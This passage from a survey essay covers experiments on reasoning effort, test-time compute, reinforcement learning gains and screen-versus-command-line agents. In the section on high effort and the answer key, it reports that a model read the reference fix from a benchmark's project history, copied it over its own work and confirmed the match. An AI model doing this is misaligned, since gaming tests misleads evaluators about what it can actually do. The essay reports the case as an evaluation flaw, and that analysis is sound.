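Sun and colleagues tested whether models could avoid this waste by recognising easy tasks in advance. The models chose a setting from the task description, but their choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest setting, check the result, and retry at the highest setting only after a failure. Compared with always using the highest setting, this policy cut the median cost by 25% on the AIME and 42% on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%, though four of the eight models cost more under this policy.

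The success rates need careful interpretation because Sun and colleagues calculated them from runs already recorded. They counted a task as solved if either setting had solved it, so the policy could not do worse than the top setting alone. The policy also gives the model a second attempt. The DeepSWE runs made it possible to separate the benefit of a second attempt from the effect of effort, by comparing three ways of using up to two attempts. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task for three of the models.

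| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% for $0.03 | 57% for $0.31 | 71% for $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% for $1.69 | 77% for $3.80 | 80% for $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% for $3.81 | 59% for $10.99 | 64% for $17.61 |

Two attempts at high effort solved the most tasks, so more thinking helped on this difficult set. Starting at low effort cut the cost by 28% to 38% but lowered the score by 3 to 14 points. The saving depends on a reliable outside check of the first attempt, which many users don't have.

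### High effort and the answer key

One of the four benchmarks had a flaw that made high effort look better than it was. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks come with each project's full history, which can include the fix that the agent is supposed to write. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. In one case it wrote its own fix, then found the official one, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly.

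After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, all eight models did worse at their top reasoning setting. Sol's solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Raising reasoning effort also helped less. The next table gives the change in solve rate from each model's lowest reasoning setting to its highest, calculated from the group's results.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
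|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +45 points | +9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +16 points | +11 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +16 points | No change |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25 points | −7 points |
| GLM-5.2 | +5 points | −11 points |
| Inkling | +48 points | +30 points |
| Kimi K3 | +27 points | +16 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25 points | +18 points |

The average gain fell from 26 points to 8. With only 44 tasks, each counts for more than two points, so the figures for single models are rough. Some of the fall may have occurred because blocking the internet removed ordinary documentation as well as answers, and because Sol, at extra-high effort, wasted steps trying to look up solutions online on 68% of the tasks. Still, a large part of what seemed to be better problem-solving was probably better searching. Other studies that used the original tasks may have the same problem.

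### Pictures that the model misreads

Whether more thinking helps also depends on what a task requires. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would score only 85%.

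More thinking helped Google's Gemini 4 Carbon little on questions that required reading an image. Its score on them rose from 66.8% at low effort to 69.9% at high effort, while its score on questions about symbols and numbers rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Over the whole test, the model wrote an average of 29 thinking tokens per answer at low effort and 6,616 at high effort.

Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the errors of all 18 models in their main comparison. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. A second judge model gave nearly the same share. The test probably overstates how common such mistakes are, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and the models had no tools for enlarging part of an image. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026),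 a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, similarly attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the picture implied.

More thinking can help one model and hurt another on a task that combines seeing with a long deduction. In *CaveBench* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues gave models seven pictures from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums. The models had to work out which hidden controls had acted on the apparatus at each of six steps, and get all six steps right. On 200 such questions, high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

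In the main test, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 84% of one-step questions correctly and Gemini 61%. A model that often misreads pictures may reason at greater length from false premises, and a mistake at one step distorts its view of the next. Another possible explanation is that Gemini ran out of room more often at high effort, because the output limit was the same at both settings, although a follow-up call asked for missing answers. More effort did not help GPT-6.1 Sol on every apparatus either. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on an optical test of stress in materials, a drop of two questions out of ten.

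### A scene that keeps changing

Benchmarks usually pause while a model thinks. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested models in the battle game League of Legends, which keeps running while they think. The models saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 36 tasks, such as buying a particular item within seven minutes. Two experienced players had shown that all 36 were possible. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

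| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Low effort won or tied for every model. For Astra, the average wait for a response grew from 7.5 seconds at low effort to 16.7 at high effort, and the number of responses per task fell from 44 to 27. In one medium-effort run, Astra took 145 seconds to respond to a screenshot it received while its character was fighting. By the next screenshot, the character had died and returned to base, and an inactivity warning now covered the spot where Astra had meant to click.

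The experiment does not prove that delay caused the lower scores. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so a drop from nine to six could easily be luck. GPT-6.1 Sol responded slightly faster at high effort than at medium, yet completed no more tasks. Speed was also of little use without accuracy, since DeepSeek's model responded fastest but often clicked in the wrong place. Pausing the game during each response would isolate the effect of delay, but Yu did not test this. Most office software does nothing until the user acts, so the results at different effort settings on OSWorld 2.0 are a better guide to ordinary screen work.

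### Outcomes that are hard to predict

More thinking may also help little when the available information barely predicts the outcome. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models rank 100 American shares on each of 241 trading days in 2024. The fixed trading rule was to buy the ten highest-ranked shares, bet against the ten lowest and hold each position for five days, with trading costs deducted. The models worked from price and trading data, from news, or from news with the company names removed. Three models and three kinds of input gave nine comparisons between low reasoning effort and the least effort the model allowed.

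None of the nine estimates showed a reliable gain. Six were positive and three negative, but the margins of error were large. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.062 percentage points a day, with a 95% interval from −0.072 to +0.196. A true gain of that size would be worth about 15% a year before compounding, but a year of data was too noisy to confirm it or rule it out. Chen and Wang describe the result as a failure to find a benefit, not as evidence of no effect.

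One test did show harm. When DeepSeek's model ranked shares from the anonymous news three times on each of 48 days, low effort reduced returns by 0.090 points a day, with a reduction in all three repetitions. But the same comparison over the full year had given a small positive estimate. Repeating the rankings reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but not in the market, so this is weak evidence that thinking hurts.

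The amount of thinking also differed greatly between settings. Based on the token counts that Chen and Wang report, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort used only about 90 reasoning tokens per task to rank 25 shares, while DeepSeek's model averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning settings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what GPT-5.6 Luna would do with a long chain of thought. DeepSeek's model did think at length, but its maximum setting did not reliably beat no reasoning in the repeated runs.

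### Earlier reports of overthinking

Researchers began to describe "overthinking" soon after the first reasoning models appeared. At first they mostly criticized waste, because models wrote long chains of thought for trivial sums. They later made the stronger claim that models abandon right answers as they keep thinking.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested that claim on two older open models with 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to set the length of their reasoning. Both did best on AIME problems at about 12,000 tokens. At 16,000, one had fallen from 55.8% to 54.9% and the other from 47.6% to 45.8%. In one example, a model reached the correct count of 220, then double-checked it and changed it to 198. Such cases do happen, but the paper's counts of them are hard to believe. It reports 79 switches from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right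 beyond 12,000 tokens, on 60 problems. A net loss of 55 answers would have reduced the score to zero, yet accuracy fell by less than a point.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls steadily as reasoning gets longer. They found almost none among standard arithmetic tests, so they built their own, including counting questions with distracting details and prediction problems with misleading correlations. Their results show that such failures are possible but give little indication of how often users would encounter them.

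Whether longer thinking helps also seems to depend on training. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long attempts at the same kinds of problem. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short attempts and 48% of its long ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short attempts and 45% of its long ones. The researchers blame Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm used to train R1, for treating long and short attempts unevenly. Their own sample supports this explanation only loosely, because a model trained with an algorithm meant to correct the imbalance behaved like R1. Long attempts may also be long because they went wrong early, in which case cutting them short would not help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*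 (2025) gives better evidence that training can remove the problem. An audio model that did worse with longer reasoning began to benefit from it once training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, although its best chains of reasoning were only about 40 tokens long.

The most famous report was Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

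Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that the full list of moves for a large tower would not fit within the output limit. A tower of n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Models that could not list the moves could still write a short program that did. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supported both sides in part. Models solved very large river crossings when a solution existed, but they still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, whose move lists fit easily within the limit. Accumulated error explains much of this trouble, since even with 99.9% accuracy on every move, only 36% of attempts at a ten-disc tower would be flawless.

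The models of 2026 still waste thinking on easy tasks, but longer thinking mostly no longer lowers their accuracy on hard mathematics. Of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested on the AIME, only DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse at its top setting than at the one below, and the two-point difference is within the margin of error. The evidence on agents is less settled. Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Models also still get distracted, though less severely. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a familiar riddle whose wording had changed.

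### What extra thinking cannot supply

A chain of thought can use only the information the model already has. More thinking cannot correct a misread picture or produce a forecast from news with no predictive information, and a screenshot becomes more out of date while the model thinks. Missing medical knowledge may likewise explain HealthBench's flat curve. Overthinking on a mathematics problem differs slightly because the model has found the right answer but cannot recognise it. Where an outside check can identify the right answer, starting at low effort and increasing it after a failure works well.

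Attempts to give the model more information can lower its score. Lin and colleagues equipped Gemini 3.8 Flash with three published systems for cropping, comparing and measuring images. One raised its score on six-step questions from 21.5% to 26.0%, while the other two cut it to 8.0% and 11.0%.

Training helped more. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 0.5% on the same questions at first and 20% after training on 9,000 simulated episodes. A further round, which trained it to favor better answers over worse ones, raised its score to 32%, well above Gemini's. In one question, an insulating plate slides into an electrical device and makes two metal leaves close. The untrained model had this rule right but treated half-closed leaves as a sign that the plate was fully in. After training, it identified the leaves as still partly open and answered correctly. The training episodes used the same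 20 kinds of apparatus as the test, so the skill may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

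## Experiments that set thinking time against model size and training

Whether a larger model or longer thinking is the cheaper way to better answers depends on how much computation a model uses over its whole lifetime. A transformer with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because the software also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. If the model learns from D tokens and then answers Q queries with T tokens each, the total is about

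$$C \approx 6ND + 2NTQ$$

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (N = 10¹¹), trains on ten trillion tokens (D = 10¹³) and writes 10,000 tokens per answer (T = 10⁴). Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵, so three billion answers use as much computation as training. If answers are ten times longer, it takes only 300 million. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that point in three days with the shorter answers and in about seven hours with the longer ones.

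Training and thinking use equal compute when Q = 3D/T, regardless of the model's size. The formula leaves out the tokens a model reads and the extra compute that attention needs as the context grows, so it underestimates the compute used by long thinking.

### Exchanging training for thinking

The Hex experiment behind Aschenbrenner's forecast comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches through a tree of possible moves before each turn. The trade-off Aschenbrenner used comes from games on a nine-by-nine board, where Jones found that about 15 times more search could replace ten times more training. Jones had thought of search as using much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. This is probably because search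 only has to improve the move at hand, while training has to improve play in every position. But each player's strength levelled off as its search tree grew, and the trees ranged only from one position to 512. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence for a trade-off as large as the ten-thousandfold one in Aschenbrenner's estimate.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the comparison for language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 high-school competition problems. The small model used extra computation to revise its answers or to run a search guided by a model trained to score individual steps. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer with no extra thinking.

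Making a model M times larger multiplies both terms of the lifetime formula by M. With the same total budget, a developer could keep the small model and multiply its computation per answer by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number it trained on. For M = 14, the small model may use 258 times its usual computation per answer if R is 0.16, but only 16 times if R is 22. A model that will see little use can afford to think much longer.

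Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them. The small model with extra thinking generally beat the large one on the three easiest levels or when R was low, while the large model was usually better on the hardest problems or when R was high. Extra thinking hardly helped on the hardest level, where the small model almost never succeeded in the first place.

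Even this mixed result overstates the benefit of thinking time. The large model got no extra thinking time, and it had trained on the same amount of data as the small one, although a model that size would normally get more. The group also used the correct answers to sort the problems, and didn't count the computation for the 2,048 attempts per problem that the sorting required. Later comparisons produced more extreme size ratios. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the same kind of problem, but the best way to use the extra computation depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

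### Training a model for the thinking it will do

Snell and colleagues used models that had already been trained. A developer who knows in advance that users will ask for many attempts might train a different model. Training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so the same compute can train a large network on little data or a small network on a lot of data. For single answers, the usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio. Small models also take less compute to run, so they can make more attempts with the same compute per question.

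Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas for this choice to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison with a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, a model with 37 million parameters could train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts, while one with 455 million could train on about 9 billion and make two. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smaller model scored 49.9% and the larger one 27.3%. Small models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio ("overtrained" models) did better on all eight tasks. They also did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where it was tried, although the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

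The scores are pass@k, so a user would need a verifier to find any correct answer among the small model's 27 attempts. On a set of easy science questions, both scores were below 0.2%. The group tested only repeated sampling, on simple tasks, with models under a billion parameters. However, developers already overtrain smaller models to make them cheap to run. Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, about 860 per parameter.

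In this experiment, the small model that beat the large one had received exactly as much training computation. Thinking time changed the best way to use a given amount of pre-training computation, but it did not make that computation any less useful.

### Larger models with chains of the same length

A larger model uses more compute per token, but it could offset some of that if it needed fewer tokens to solve a problem. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such savings in five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI had made all five by distillation, which means training smaller models on chains of thought from a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, checking whether a string has an even number of ones, and looking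 up an item in a list. The lists had between 2 and 500 items.

The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list:

$$p(n) \approx p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here p₀ is the success rate for very short lists, p_∞ is the floor for very long ones, and ν measures how quickly performance declines. For addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. It grew in proportion to N^0.69, so doubling the parameters extended the manageable list by about 60%. Independent errors would produce an exponential decline. If the errors were independent, the smallest model made an error on almost 4% of the numbers and the largest on less than 0.3%.

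However, the larger models did not write systematically shorter solutions. For a list that both could add, the 70-billion-parameter model used about as many tokens as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and each token took 47 times as much computation. The larger model was worth using only on lists that the smaller one got wrong too often. In these experiments, scale made each step more reliable without reducing the number of steps, so larger models could usefully write longer chains.

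#### How far small models are a guide

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, so the measured trade-offs between thinking time and model size or training probably do not apply to frontier models. Extra thinking helped most where the base model already had some chance of success, and this pattern has more support. AISI saw something similar in commercial models, where ten times the budget would not have let older models match newer ones on the harder tasks.

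The finding on token use may well be specific to the distilled models, which all learned to imitate the same teacher. In Raschka's comparison of two GPT-5.6 models, the larger one needed fewer tokens. When developers penalise length during reinforcement learning, they reward a capable model for being brief, but training by imitation includes no such reward. DeepSeek-AI also built the five distilled models on different base models, so size was not the only difference between them.

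### Whether training adds ability or reliability

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model produce its occasional right answers more often, its gains depend on what the model learned in pre-training. If it teaches the model new skills, those gains could continue even if pre-training stalled.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving both models many attempts. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 competition problems.

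| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was far better than the base model with one attempt and slightly worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters and on programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the solve rate at every number of attempts.

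Training can raise one score and lower the other because it can make a model more likely to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average chance of solving a problem is 10.5% with one attempt and 96% with 256. If training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.05%, the average rises to 40% with one attempt and falls to 56% with 256.

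The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Models trained with each of six algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems with 256 attempts, close to the base model's 69.1%. The training was also short by current standards. It ran for 450 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or about 460,000 attempts, while Reflection reports more than 100 million for its Beam model.

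#### Lucky guesses

Some of the base models' successes on mathematics may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a fixed share of the attempts is right, which quickly lowers the score of a model that guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead gives credit only when the reasoning is also right. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters kept its lead over its base model. However, a model with only 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning.

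Guessing cannot explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful chains of thought for some of the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one chain was sound. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

The same weakness affects a measure from Microsoft. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of a reasoning model's advantage an ordinary model could recover with several attempts and a perfect verifier. Its "conventional-to-reasoning gap" is the difference between the best reasoning model's average score and the share of problems that an ordinary model such as GPT-4o solves at least once in five attempts. The gap was only 3.5 points on GPQA, the set of expert science questions, and 5.5 on questions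 about maps, but it was large on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points.

GPQA is a multiple-choice test, though, and five random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time. The map questions are also multiple-choice, while the tasks with large gaps required the model to produce its own answer. The small gaps may therefore reflect the test format as much as GPT-4o's ability.

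The route problems are harder to guess. With 256 attempts, GPT-4o's score on an easy set of them rose from 42% to 95%, almost as high as o1's, but its score on a hard set barely improved. *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, the group's own summary, adds that on the hardest route problems, o1 gained much more than GPT-4o from feedback on its wrong answers. Reasoning training may therefore make later thinking more useful. OpenAI has not said how the two models' pre-training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

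#### Longer training and harder tasks

Several groups have reported that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the developers of a system called ProRL argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved. In *KARL* (2026), which trained agents rather than single-answer models, the trained model's best result from two attempts beat its base model's best from sixteen. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to an unfinished base model raised its scores both with one attempt and with 32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more consistent.

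Sixteen or 32 attempts are too few to settle the question, because Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds. If a model fails m times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence. The rate could be as high as 17% after 16 failures and 1.2% after 256.

Cai, Fang and colleagues did use 256 attempts in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the average score of five models by −0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The group then tried three rounds of another procedure. In each round, they chose 20 problems that the model could barely solve or not solve at all, showed it a stronger model's solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised the score by 9.8 points over the base models. The procedure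 is a practical way to extend what a model can solve, and it used strikingly few worked solutions. But the new reasoning may have come from the stronger model, and Yue and colleagues already accepted that distillation adds ability.

### What the evidence of late 2026 adds

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed accounting. It compares 20 published models with the models their developers started reinforcement learning from, and divides each gain into finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (being right more often once finished) and reach (solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts, minus the reverse cases).

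With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change, so much of what looked like better reasoning came from fitting the answer within the limit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models with 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models solved 68% of these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On these problems, longer thinking did replace training, though it used up to 16 times as many tokens.

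When the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers, most of the gain from training came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve. Solving problems that the starting model could not solve added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. One of the 20 trained models was a later version of ProRL. At the token limit used in its training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing more answers.

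Yang's starting models could already reason at length, so they had less left to learn than a plain base model. Eight failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible with a success rate of 31%. But this makes it easier to count a problem as newly solvable after training, and the measured gain in solvable problems was still tiny. A smaller experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives similar evidence. Reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts.

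#### A few different decisions

The sceptical view is usually called "sharpening", which can mean two things. Training might make the base model's most likely answers even more likely, or it might favour right answers that the base model can produce but does not prefer. Recent experiments count against the first possibility.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained three small models either to make their already likely responses more likely or to give correct answers. The first approach brought limited gains and was fundamentally unstable, while rewarding correct answers brought robust gains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce the benefit of training without changing the base model, using a sampling method that in effect raises the probability of each response to the fourth power and rescales. The method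 added 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so the substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. The substitutions also made responses nearly twice as long, so the substituted tokens included the ones that kept the model thinking.

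With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Training had evidently suppressed some of the base model's useful variety. The base model could carry out nearly all of the reasoning, but it often failed to choose the right direction at a few important points. These results come mainly from a model with 4 billion parameters. They show the effect of one training run, and a long run at a large company may change a model much more.

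### What would settle the dispute

On long tasks, reliability and ability become harder to distinguish. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 95%. On each step, the model has only become more reliable, since the base model already succeeded half the time. But the base model would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, while the trained model would complete it 36% of the time. A user would reasonably call that a new ability. Most of the experiments above used short problems, so they could easily miss gains of this kind.

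In a decisive test, researchers would start with a base model whose training data they can inspect. They would train it for around 100 million attempts using only reinforcement learning, without solutions from a stronger model. The test problems would require new programs or proofs that software can check and nobody can guess. Suppose the trained model solved some of these problems in more than half of its attempts, while the base model, with the same number of tokens per attempt, failed 10,000 times on each. The base model's success rate on each would then almost certainly be below 0.03%, and training would have added an ability that repeated attempts by the base model could not practically match. If the base model instead solved nearly all of them within 10,000 attempts, training would mainly have made the model more reliable. To find out whether any new ability went beyond reliably combining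 old skills, the researchers would also have to test the individual steps.

None of the experiments above combines these conditions, but a large developer could run one that does. For the model with 100 billion parameters in the opening example, 10,000 attempts at each of 100 problems, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take about a three-thousandth of the pre-training computation. The reinforcement learning would take much more, roughly 13%.

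## Experiments that give the same tasks to screen agents and command-line agents

As with reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether screen control lets a model do new things or only gives it another way to do what it could already do with code. For example, if an agent can already rename 200 photographs by typing one command, being able to click on each of them doesn't let it do anything new.

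A fair comparison of screen agents and command-line agents gives both the same goal, files and verifier, and controls what each may do. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide this comparison, because they give the two kinds of agent different tasks, starting files and checks, and they don't always restrict how an agent works. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents can solve many of OSWorld's supposedly graphical tasks through the command line, so a high score there doesn't prove that the tasks needed a screen. Several groups ran fair comparisons in 2026, and they disagree about which interface is better.

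### 440 tasks through two interfaces

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, covering 12 kinds of work from audio editing to spreadsheets. They took most of the material from an existing set of screen tasks and rewrote the instructions to describe only the result instead of steps on the screen. After each run, a program checked the saved files and settings, and a task counted as solved only if every check passed.

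Zhou and colleagues restricted each agent's actions through its instructions. The screen agent could click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts, but could not open a terminal, even by clicking on it. The command-line agent could make changes only with commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source project that wraps desktop programs in sets of commands. It could read files but not edit them directly or write a script to do so. If no suitable command existed, it had to declare the task infeasible.

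The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, solved 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 48.2%. This comparison understates the screen's advantage, because GPT-5.5 is the newer model. The three models that used both interfaces all did far better with the screen.

| Model | Solved by screen | Solved by commands | Average time by screen | Average time by commands |
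|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

The three models scored almost the same when they used commands, which suggests that they faced a common obstacle. GPT-5.5 solved twice as many tasks with the same commands, so a better model could get around part of that obstacle.

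Two tasks show what held each kind of agent back. In one, the agents had to draw a four-page diagram of a software system in draw.io. Every command-line agent passed by adding named shapes and connectors directly, while every screen agent failed, typically running out of steps with most of the diagram missing. In the other, they had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in the sound editor Audacity. Every screen agent did this using the program's label track, while every command-line agent failed because the available commands did not reliably save labels in the project. A saved diagram is mostly a list of shapes and connections, so commands suit the diagram task well even though it looks like the more visual of the two.

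### What the missing commands were worth

To measure this obstacle, Zhou and colleagues had Codex compare the commands for each program with its checks. The commands could reliably produce the required result for only 37.6% of the checks. An agent can solve a larger share of tasks than that, probably because tasks use some checks much more often than others. Codex then repaired or added commands until every check had one that worked. With the completed set, GPT-5.5 solved 305 tasks (69.3%), up from 212.

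| Kind of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47% | 55% | 67% |
| Audio | 73% | 43% | 82% |
| Notes and references | 43% | 22% | 82% |
| CAD and 3D | 47% | 67% | 73% |
| Graphics debugging | 51% | 10% | 49% |
| Documents | 51% | 64% | 56% |
| Video and streaming | 61% | 61% | 87% |
| Spreadsheets | 61% | 47% | 42% |
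| Presentations | 78% | 47% | 66% |
| Communication | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Game development | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 88% | 35% | 35% |

Codex knew which details the tests would inspect when it repaired the commands, so 69.3% is an upper bound on what more complete commands would have given this agent under these rules. Someone writing commands for a reference manager in advance has to guess which functions users will need, and even the repaired set would probably have gaps on new tasks. The screen agent received no comparable help, so the 10-point lead over it is not a fair comparison.

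The researchers also read 80 failed runs from each interface. They attributed 94% of the command-line failures to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. If these had been the only problems, repairing the commands would have raised the success rate to about 97%. It reached only 69%, so many of the tasks must have had other difficulties too. GPT-5.5 solved 6 of 17 web tasks both before and after the repairs, while the screen agent solved 15. The small declines on documents and spreadsheets amount to three and two tasks, which could easily be luck.

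Part of the difficulty is that a graphical program fills in details that a command-line agent has to know. One task was to create a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and the label "Planet" in FreeCAD, a design program. When a person adds a sphere from the menu, FreeCAD gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the verifier checked for an object with that name. The command-line agent failed because it had used "Planet" as the internal name, although the instruction had not mentioned an internal name. A user might well have been satisfied with the result. Using the same check for both agents can therefore favor the screen agent, because the check may depend on defaults of the graphical interface.

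Screen agents failed for different reasons. In 61% of the sampled failures, they took steps in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped too early. In the rest, they could not find the right control. One agent created three audio labels correctly, went through an export dialog and declared the task finished without noticing that no file had appeared.

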